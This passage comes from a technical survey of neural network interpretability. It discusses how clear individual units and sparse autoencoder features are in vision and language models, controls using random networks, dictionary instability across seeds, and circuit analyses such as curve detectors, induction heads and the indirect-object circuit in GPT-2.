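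A photograph at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations ranks about 13,000th out of 1.3 million, so it may show something quite different from the top 200. The harder test would be unfair if units had one meaning at the very top of their range and another just below it. Zimmermann and colleagues checked fifteen GoogLeNet units and found that their activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This makes a sudden change of meaning unlikely, but the images that activate a polysemantic unit could still shift gradually from mostly cats to mostly cars as activation falls.

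Units that people found easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones. A score of 80% therefore mostly measures how well people recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, and is poor evidence that they could predict the unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

### A program in place of the participants

The human study cost about $12,000 and covered only a small fraction of the units in nine models. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participants with a program that picks the test image more similar to the examples that strongly activate the unit. Its choices matched people's reasonably well for early layers of a ResNet-50 but less well for later ones. They then used a related measure, the similarity among the images that most activate a unit or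 direction, to compare units with other directions in activation space. Directions found by clustering activations scored higher than the units, as one would expect from superposition.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, came much closer to human performance with a similarity measure that its developers had tuned to human judgements. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the strong and weak test images, E⁺ and E⁻ the strong and weak examples, and s(q, E) the average similarity between an image and a set of examples. The program calculates

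D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and converts D into a probability of choosing correctly, which is ½ when D is zero and approaches 1 as D grows. For example, if the strong test image has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.2 to the weak ones, and the weak test image has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, then D = 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5. The unit's score is the average probability over twenty trials.

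These scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores from the earlier study. Because only about thirty people had judged each unit, chance variation in their answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The team then had the program pick the 42 clearest and 42 least clear untested units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to judge them. The program predicted average scores of 0.99 for the clearest units and about 0.6 for the least clear, and the human scores came close to both. The average of 80% therefore includes some units that almost everyone gets right and others on which people do barely better than guessing.

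Zimmermann and colleagues then ran the program on more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units were about equally clear in every model, and the models differed mostly in how unclear their worst units were. Wider layers tended to have clearer units, as the theory of superposition would predict if extra units reduce the need for features to share them. However, width may be correlated with other properties, such as depth. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have less clear units, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a small exploratory comparison, the entries of sparse autoencoders were no clearer than the original units.

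Zimmermann and colleagues followed a single ResNet-50 through 100 passes over ImageNet. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved. This is the most difficult result to reconcile with the argument that general features are understandable, because if better generalisation brought clearer features, the score should have risen with accuracy. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

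The scoring method may exaggerate the decline because it rewards visual resemblance. A unit that detects the colour blue would score highly, since all its images look alike. A unit that detects musical instruments would score lower, although most people could name what it detects from pictures of a violin, a drum and a trumpet. The human participants also had to match images, so the method's agreement with them doesn't remove this problem.

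The 835 models differed in their training data, but all had at least some final training on ImageNet. The survey mainly compares them by accuracy, depth and width.

### Passing by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic flaw in the two-image test. A participant can pass by working out what the unit does not respond to. If the weak examples and one of the test images show corn, the participant can correctly choose the other image without knowing what the unit responds to.

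To measure how much this helps, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, 25,000th out of 50,000. These carry almost no information about what excites the unit, so people should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

The test therefore inflates scores by different amounts for different models. In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%. Colin and colleagues point out that the order reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline, since ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline of 60.0% and the ViT is more than 26 points above its baseline of 53.6%. This reversal holds only if subtracting the baseline is the right correction. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, while the ViT could gain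 about 46. With the informative examples, both models achieved about 57% of their possible gain, which makes them equal by that measure. Either way, the older test can't rank models that are a few points apart.

This also weakens the finding that training on 400 million images made no difference. Colin and colleagues ran their control on two models trained on ImageNet. The CLIP versions may have had higher or lower baselines, so equal scores could hide a difference of several points in either direction.

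### Pointing and describing

Their own tests have no second image to eliminate. They also replace units with directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the final representation of each model. To choose directions to test, they trained a simple classifier on top of each model and took 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category. For each photograph, they picked the three directions that mattered most to the classifier's answer. Because some directions were picked for more than one photograph, this gave between 545 and 1,305 different directions per model.

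A participant sees a synthetic image that activates the direction, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the direction is active. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph and records how the activation changes.

In the pointing task, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where the direction should be active. Let p be the share of the new photograph's heatmap with values no higher than the value at the click, and m the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

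0.5 × p/m if p is less than m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

Suppose the mean is higher than 70% of the heatmap, so that m = 0.7. A click on a spot more active than 85% of the heatmap scores 0.75, and a click on a spot more active than 35% scores 0.25. A click on a spot of average activity scores 0.5, although Colin and colleagues describe that score as the chance level. Someone who clicked at random would average 0.75 − m/2, which is 0.4 in this example and lower if the activity is confined to a smaller area.

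However, people don't click at random and may just choose the main object, where a direction that matters for classification is often active. A control with uninformative examples, like the one that revealed the flaw in the older test, would show how much such habits affect the results.

In the describing task, participants briefly describe what the direction represents and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues score the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, according to a CLIP model, between the description and small crops of the nine photographs around the point of strongest activity. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same direction.

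### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues tested two supervised models, trained on labelled images, and four foundation models, trained on broad data for many uses. Of the foundation models, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. The models are all about the same size except the supervised ViT-S, which is smaller. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

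| Model | Training | Pointing (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

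The supervised ViT-B beat all four foundation models in pointing, plausibility and agreement. The differences in plausibility are small, but the scores also span a narrow range. A description paired with the wrong direction scores 0.19 on average, and the highest scores are around 0.35. Confidence was a poor guide to understanding, since people felt most confident about DINOv2, which came last in pointing and agreement.

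The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. ViT-B, the only supervised model that matches the foundation models in size, beat the smaller ViT-S by 5.7 points in pointing, nearly as much as it beat CLIP. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B fell to 73.8, DINOv3 to 72.4 and CLIP to 72.2. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

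Automatic measures can disagree about which model is easier to understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared directions found by sparse autoencoders in DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT. In their main test, one program writes captions for sixteen squares of each photograph. A language model then uses the captions and activations from five photographs to infer what a direction represents, and predicts its activity in ten others. With three kinds of autoencoder and three collections of photographs, DINOv2 scored higher than the ViT in eight of the nine combinations. On another measure, which rates the similarity of the images that activate a direction most strongly, the ViT scored higher in all nine.

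There is little evidence that the caption test reflects human understanding. Chiaburu and colleagues checked it with sixteen people and two directions, and found a correlation of 0.62 across fourteen images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Colin and colleagues have far more human data, so their ranking deserves more weight, but a claim that one family of models is clearer than another still depends heavily on the measure of clarity.

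### Concentrated and scattered features

The best predictor of clarity in Colin and colleagues' study was spatial concentration, or how far a direction's activity is confined to a small part of the image. They measured it on the heatmaps with

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels and xᵢ the heatmap's value at pixel i. H is 0 if the activity is the same everywhere and 1 if it is all in one pixel. For an image of four pixels, two equally active pixels and two inactive ones give H = (2 − √2)/(2 − 1), or about 0.59. The answer is the same whether the two active pixels are neighbours or in opposite corners, so the formula measures how few pixels are active rather than how close together they are.

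Across the six models, average concentration correlated with pointing scores (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This is probably because activity in one small area shows people which object or part matters, while scattered activity makes them guess what several regions have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 in pointing.

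Part of this relationship may come from the design of the tests, because participants see the same heatmaps that are used to measure concentration. Random clicks score lower on concentrated directions, so the formula for pointing scores doesn't favour them, but a small bright spot is easier to learn from. Colin and colleagues also calculated more than thirty correlations with only six models, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. But the correlations for concentration are among the strongest, and all three measures agree.

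Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea in their 2023 study. They measured the local contrast in each unit's activation map, expecting units with a clear peak in one place to be easier to understand, but the correlations with human scores ranged only from −0.24 to 0.14. How rarely a unit was active didn't predict its score either. The study compared units within the same model, while Colin and colleagues compared averages of whole models. Concentrated activation could therefore be a by-product of some training methods that also make features clear for other reasons. Participants in the two-image test also never had to say where a feature was, so the test may have missed an advantage of concentration that matters when people point to features.

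Colin and colleagues found that six models' performance on tasks didn't significantly predict how clear their units were. The tasks were classifying ImageNet photographs, dividing images into regions and telling which patches belong to the same object. The researchers conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated, which is too strong, because with only six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in size to be significant. The correlations between classification scores and clarity ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, close to the roughly −0.5 that the automatic survey found across 835 models, so better classifiers may well be somewhat harder to understand.

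Models that judged broad similarities as people do, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass, did score higher for clarity on one of the two data sets that Colin and colleagues used. Agreement with people about fine visual differences did not detectably predict clarity. This gives some support to the idea that features are readable when they match human concepts, but it does not explain where the match comes from.

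### Broad data and a home advantage

Among the six models, the foundation models learned from broad data and had less clear units than the supervised models. This may not count against the diversity hypothesis, because the training objective changed along with the data. The supervised models learned to sort images into categories that people had named, and labels had already made a large difference in Network Dissection.

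The supervised models may not have had narrower training data. Colin and colleagues identify them only as supervised ViTs from timm, a public library of trained models, and don't name their training sets. Some ViTs in the library were trained only on the usual version of ImageNet, while others were first trained on a larger version with about 14 million photographs in some 21,000 categories. If the study used the second kind, it compared models that were all trained on broad data.

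Colin and colleagues also used ImageNet at every stage of the test. They trained the autoencoders on its photographs, chose directions by their importance for its categories, and used its photographs as examples. That suits a model that learned to tell those categories apart. A direction in SigLIP that represents handwriting or road maps would rarely matter for classifying ImageNet, so it would probably never enter the test. Other directions might be included but look confusing. For instance, the strongest ImageNet photographs for a direction that represents celebrations might show a cake, a balloon and a bow tie, and a participant might not see the connection. The autoencoders reproduced the foundation models' activity at least as well as that of the supervised models, so poor reproduction doesn't explain the gap. But an autoencoder can accurately reproduce a model's response to ImageNet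 and still miss what the model represents in other images.

The 2023 comparison has the same weakness, because the CLIP models had learned from 400 million images but the examples came from ImageNet. It also changed the training objective from predicting labels to matching images with captions.

None of these human tests included a model trained on narrow data. In CoinRun, the share of interpretable features stopped rising after 30,000 levels, so an experiment that started with that many levels would have found no effect of diversity. The comparisons between ImageNet and larger collections may also have started above the point where more variety helps.

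## Surveys of neurons and features in language models

Tests with human participants, like those used on vision models, are too slow to cover every part of a language model. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and a sparse autoencoder can add many thousands of features. Most surveys of language models therefore use other language models in place of people.

### Scoring a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the basic method. A language model reads passages together with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A second model, or a second copy of the same one, sees only the explanation and some text, and predicts the activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions p:

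r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a neuron with the explanation "words about weather".

| Token | Heavy | rain | fell | on | the | bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 3, so r = 42/√(54 × 78), or about 0.65. The explanation misses the neuron's response to "bank". Without that token, the score would be 0.98. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of text. If the neuron's strongest activations all come from passages about rain, a test on only those passages will make the explanation look almost perfect.

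Later surveys often use two tests that take less compute than predicting every activation. In detection, a model reads the explanation and picks out the passages it expects to activate the neuron. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the neuron. Researchers usually report the probability that the model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

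### The neurons of GPT-2

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL and score the explanations. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI, which published the work, reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

A low score can mean that the neuron is hard to understand or that GPT-4 explained it badly. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's, and scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations after thinking of counterexamples. Today's models would probably explain more of these neurons, but a highly polysemantic neuron has no short explanation. The method also covers only half of local analysis, because it ignores the neuron's effects. A neuron that fires on full stops could help predict a capital letter or count sentences.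 Neurons were also easier to explain in models trained with different activation functions.

Researchers have also looked for readable parts among neurons that reappear in separately trained models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most similar neuron in each of the others by correlating activations over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the correlation obtained after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5. Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small, and nobody knows whether the difference is due to size.

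The universal neurons usually have clear interpretations. Many fire on a single word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, there is a neuron that responds to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. Others respond to a comma just before the current token, a position in the text, plurals or medical writing.

Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the output. From about the middle of the model onwards, more and more neurons raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of such a set become more common. These suppressing neurons fire more often when the next token does belong to the set, perhaps because the model uses several imperfect estimates to correct one another. One neuron in the last layer hardly favours any token over another. Raising its activation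 makes the model less certain by shrinking the differences between all its predictions. Another group of neurons can effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token, from which it gets almost no information. A list of the passages that activate such a neuron would probably not reveal its function.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and become more common. More than 80% of them remain universal at the next stage examined, and removing universal neurons clearly harms the models' predictions.

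All the models that Gurnee and colleagues compared had the same architecture and training data, the best possible conditions for finding matches. The data therefore doesn't determine what individual neurons respond to, at least by this measure. It could still determine the features, if each model spreads the same features over its neurons differently.

### Dictionary entries compared with neurons

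Bricken and colleagues found some evidence for that possibility in their one-layer language model. They trained a second model from a different random seed, then trained an autoencoder on each model. The typical dictionary entry had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron.

They also had a team member score how interpretable neurons and entries were, without knowing which was which. The annotator saw examples from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest. The median score was 12 for entries and 0 for neurons. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, and a 0 meant the annotator couldn't come up with a hypothesis. The sample was small (162 neurons and entries), but automated tests gave similar results. When Claude used its explanations to judge which tokens a neuron or entry makes more likely, it was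 right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons (chance is 50%).

Even good entries are less clear when they are weakly active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate one entry. That share is 98% when the entry is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active.

The autoencoder's features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but this could be due to the text rather than to what the network learned, since activations depend on both. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "file". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. The team concluded that training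 had created richer structure than the text alone provides.

### Readable features in networks that never learned

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this control, with a more worrying result, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights. In another, they kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network, and replaced only the other weights. They also used the models as they were before the first training step.

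For each autoencoder, they had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen entries and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones, and in the largest model the curves overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which may be why Bricken and colleagues saw a clearer difference in a one-layer model.

In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained network with random noise, newly generated each time the token appeared. The scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method can therefore give meaningless entries low scores, and the entries from random networks do respond to something that a short description captures.

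In a network with random weights, the same list of numbers still enters every time the word "rain" appears. The weights scramble the list in much the same way each time, so "rain" produces a recognisable pattern in later layers. An autoencoder can give that pattern its own entry, and "the word rain" is then an excellent description of it. The entry reflects the vocabulary and the text that the researchers fed in, because the network hasn't learned anything about rain.

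The mathematics is simplest for a single layer of weights without any further processing. Suppose the inputs are sums of a few features, x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of mostly zeros and D contains the features' directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

which is again a sum of the same few features, now with the directions in WD. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can make activations look sparser than their inputs. They passed word vectors and pure noise through a small random network, and autoencoders could represent both more sparsely afterwards. Some of the apparent structure may therefore come from the architecture. They don't know which of the two effects matters more in the random transformers.

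Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how evenly an entry's activity is spread across tokens. If pᵢ is the share that falls on token i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 for an entry that fires on one token and ln 8, about 2.1, for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, the entropy rises from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract properties. In random networks, it tends to be lower and doesn't rise like this. High entropy alone isn't enough to show learning, since it was also high when the inputs were noise. An entry that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate description is much better evidence.

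An entry's effect on the output is also useful evidence. Bricken and colleagues point out that the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on how later parts of the network use them. If an entry that responds to Arabic script also makes Arabic tokens more likely, the network must have learned that connection. A random network has no such connections to find, because its predictions are useless.

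The control seriously limits what surveys can show about the effect of training data. Suppose one language model is trained on children's stories and another on the whole internet, and 80% of the entries in both have accurate descriptions. If random networks also reached 80%, the test couldn't have detected a difference, so the result wouldn't count against the diversity hypothesis. If the model trained on the internet scored higher, the cause might be the text used for its autoencoder. A better experiment would use the same text for both autoencoders, add a random network for comparison, and measure how abstract the entries are as well as how well a model can describe them. The surveys in this section don't include such an experiment.

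However, the control doesn't show that training data is irrelevant. Heap and colleagues state that they don't claim autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, and the features they saw in later layers of trained models were more complex. If the diversity hypothesis applies separately to each level of abstraction, training should matter least for single-word features, because words are already distinct when they enter the network. The experiments also cover only the Pythia family and one collection of text. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. In chess, a useful idea like a fork, where one piece attacks two others, isn't present in the input the way a word is.

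In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and instead restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They either fixed part of it at random values or limited how far its directions could move from a random start. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). This is slightly weaker evidence against autoencoders than it appears, because the restricted version that came closest on description scores could still learn quite a lot. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starts (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), which still lets a direction reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to its start.

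Their artificial data gives a more direct reason for doubt. The true features were known, and the results suggest that an autoencoder can reproduce activity fairly well without finding the features that produced it. Each example combined about 20 of 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Three of four popular autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

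### Dictionaries that change with the seed

If an autoencoder finds the features that a network uses, training it again should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders trained on the same activations in the same order, with only the random seed changed. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity. A pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the weights that determine when an entry is active and for the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

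Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 entries, shared 42% of their entries. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 entries, shared 30%. When they compared nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight.

Shared entries had better descriptions on average, but some unshared entries were also readable. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865, while its closest counterpart in the other dictionary had a different meaning and scored 0.56. A single dictionary therefore leaves out readable features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a network's activity, rather than a complete list of what the network uses. Barez and colleagues list this instability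 among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

The amount of agreement depends on the autoencoder. It was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. An older design, which penalises large values and doesn't fix how many entries can be active, was more stable. The instability also makes it harder to compare training sets, because two dictionaries can differ greatly even when they come from the same network.

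Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more optimistic account. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each entry reappeared, matching entries only by direction. About half the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable entries harmed the autoencoder's copy of the layer's activity and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The fourfold difference roughly made up for the lower activity of unstable entries. Descriptions mentioned fragments of words for 39% of unstable entries and 11% of stable ones.

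Much of the instability may come from an arbitrary choice of axes. Two people can describe places on the same map using different axes, one measuring how far north and east they are and the other how far north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions from one run differ individually from those of another, but span much the same space. They reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but found those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation is possible, though it may not account for every unstable entry in a real model.

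If the explanation is right, the unstable entries reflect something real, but a person who studies them one at a time is studying the wrong parts. More training doesn't eliminate them, since about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. But stability does distinguish learning from chance. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score well.

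### A better case for neurons

Two papers from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. With all other neurons fixed at their average values, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference between verb forms almost perfectly, and autoencoders need about as many parts. Earlier comparisons used the output of a whole layer of neurons, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, which made the circuits about a hundred times larger.

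Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that learned dictionaries often contain the neurons themselves. They studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. They called a dictionary entry a "neuron feature" if its input weights and output direction both closely matched those of a single neuron. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a minority of the dictionary but a large share of the activity in later layers, often more than half. They were much rarer in early layers.

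Most of the stable entries, meaning those that reappeared with a new seed, were also neuron features. In one set of transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, this was true of 7,600 of the 9,800 stable entries in the smallest dictionary. A dictionary with a million entries had only about 22,000 stable ones, close to 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer (one for each neuron's positive activation and one for its negative activation). In some transcoders, many of the other entries had hardly moved from their random starting points. But transcoders of another type had a substantial number of stable entries that matched no neuron. The finding also doesn't fully explain the stable entries in GPT-2, because Gerasimov and colleagues studied the running list of numbers that each token carries between layers, which has no neurons of its own.

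The low scores that Bricken and colleagues gave neurons can be compatible with this, because they sampled the whole range of activations, and a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. In an automatic test on Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as clear as transcoder entries when they used only the strongest activations, but clearly worse when they sampled the whole range. Strong activations also seem to matter most for the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer and added a simple trained correction. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the layer with a transcoder did, although the transcoder copied the layer's output more accurately.

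Transcoders still pick out some things that individual neurons do not. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder entry responded to the right phrase in about 76% of cases, while hardly any neurons did. The share for neurons was higher, at 20%, in a Gemma 4 model with a mixture-of-experts design, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them for each token. This suggests that architecture is one reason some networks have more specific neurons. Gemma 3 4B represented the colour red with three polysemantic neurons, and a transcoder combined neurons into entries that responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski used no human ratings, and they are unsure whether the model represents such entries or the transcoder only makes them easy to see.

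## Removing and replacing parts: circuits that have been worked out

To learn what a part of a network does, researchers interfere with it and measure how the output changes. Even a good description of when the part is active doesn't show that the rest of the network uses it.

The simplest way to interfere is ablation, which switches a part off. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero, which can be misleading because the part may never output zero in normal operation. Suppose a unit's output always lies between 4 and 6, and the next layer has adapted to an average of 5. A zero then disturbs the next layer much more than losing the unit's information would. Mean ablation avoids this by fixing the output at its average, so the network loses only the information in the variation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy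 results and used averages instead.

Ablation shows that a part matters, but not what information it carries. Researchers investigate that with patching, which replaces a part's output on one input with its output on another. Suppose a model completes "Rome is in" with "Italy". If patching in one part's output from "Paris is in" changes the answer to "France", that part carries information about the city. The most demanding test is replacement, in which researchers write their own version of a part and put it into the network. If the network then works as well as before, they have probably understood what matters about the part, at least for the inputs they tried.

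### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

The best-known replacement experiment involves the curve detectors in InceptionV1, ten of which are in layer 3b. *Curve Detectors* took months of work, although understanding the detectors was expected to take a week.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes the substitute that the team built by hand. Each stage, from edges to lines to curves, repeats one pattern of weights at different rotations, so understanding one orientation is enough to understand them all. A short description can therefore cover about 50,000 weights.

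In a preliminary experiment, the team put the hand-written substitute into InceptionV1. Setting the original curve units to zero lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.3%, and the substitute recovered half of that loss. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021) that replacing pieces of a network without making it worse would provide stronger evidence than there is for anything else people think they know about neural networks.

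He has doubts about this result. The sample was so small that the real effect could be quite different. Recovering half of the loss may also be less impressive than it sounds, because setting units to zero could do far more damage than training a network without them. A crude substitute that got only some overall statistics right might then do just as well. Mean ablation, which fixes the curve units at their averages, would be a useful comparison. If it recovered 40% of the loss, the hand-written algorithm would account for only another 10%. However, the substitute was at an obvious disadvantage because it worked in greyscale, and Christiano expected much cleaner results from further work.

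Christiano also suspects that curve detectors are among the easiest parts to understand, and that replacing even one randomly chosen unit could be much harder. *Curve Detectors* chose curves partly because artificial ones are easy to draw and only a few layers separate these units from the pixels, which supports his suspicion. Christiano expects many other units to be complicated messes that make sense only alongside their neighbours. He compares them to the transistors in a computer, for which the word "polysemantic" hardly means anything. But he would have predicted the same of the networks of 2021, and he takes the success with curves as a sign that those networks may be simpler than he thought.

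The team found curve detectors in every vision model it examined in detail. They form whether a network learns to name objects, using ImageNet, or scenes, using Places. The detectors in both kinds of network even have the same odd side effect, a preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve. Both collections consist of varied photographs, however, so the comparison can't show whether the detectors would also form in a network trained on narrow data.

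### Heads that continue a pattern

The most studied circuits in language models consist of attention heads. An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If an article mentions "Nadia Okafor" and "Nadia" appears again ten sentences later, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers do this. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it, so the list of numbers for "Okafor" records that "Nadia" came just before. At the second "Nadia", the induction head attends to the token with that record, "Okafor", and raises the probability that it comes next. Transformers with only one layer don't develop induction heads, because the second step needs the result of an earlier layer.

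The researchers define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one earlier in the sequence, and make the model more likely to predict that token next. The model can't have memorised a random sequence during training, so the head must apply a rule that works for any tokens. The induction head is therefore a good example of a part that is both general and understandable.

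Olsson and colleagues also propose that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's improvement at predicting text as it reads more of it. They measure this as the average loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th, so a more negative number means more learning. They followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In-context learning improved sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads could form, the improvement shifted too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

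The evidence for large models is mainly correlational, and something else that changes at the same point in training could be the cause. The claim that these heads copy repeated sequences is much better supported than the claim that they explain most in-context learning. Some of them also seem to match patterns in more abstract ways, so a description based on their behavior on random tokens may cover only part of what they do.

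### Choosing between Mary and John

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", can be found simply by ruling out any name that appears twice and outputting the one that is left. They found that 26 of the heads do something like this.

| Type of head | Where it acts | What it attends to | What it contributes |
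|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | the first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | the second "John" | the first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | the second "John" | "went" | the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | the final "to" | the second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
| Name mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | a higher probability for "Mary" |

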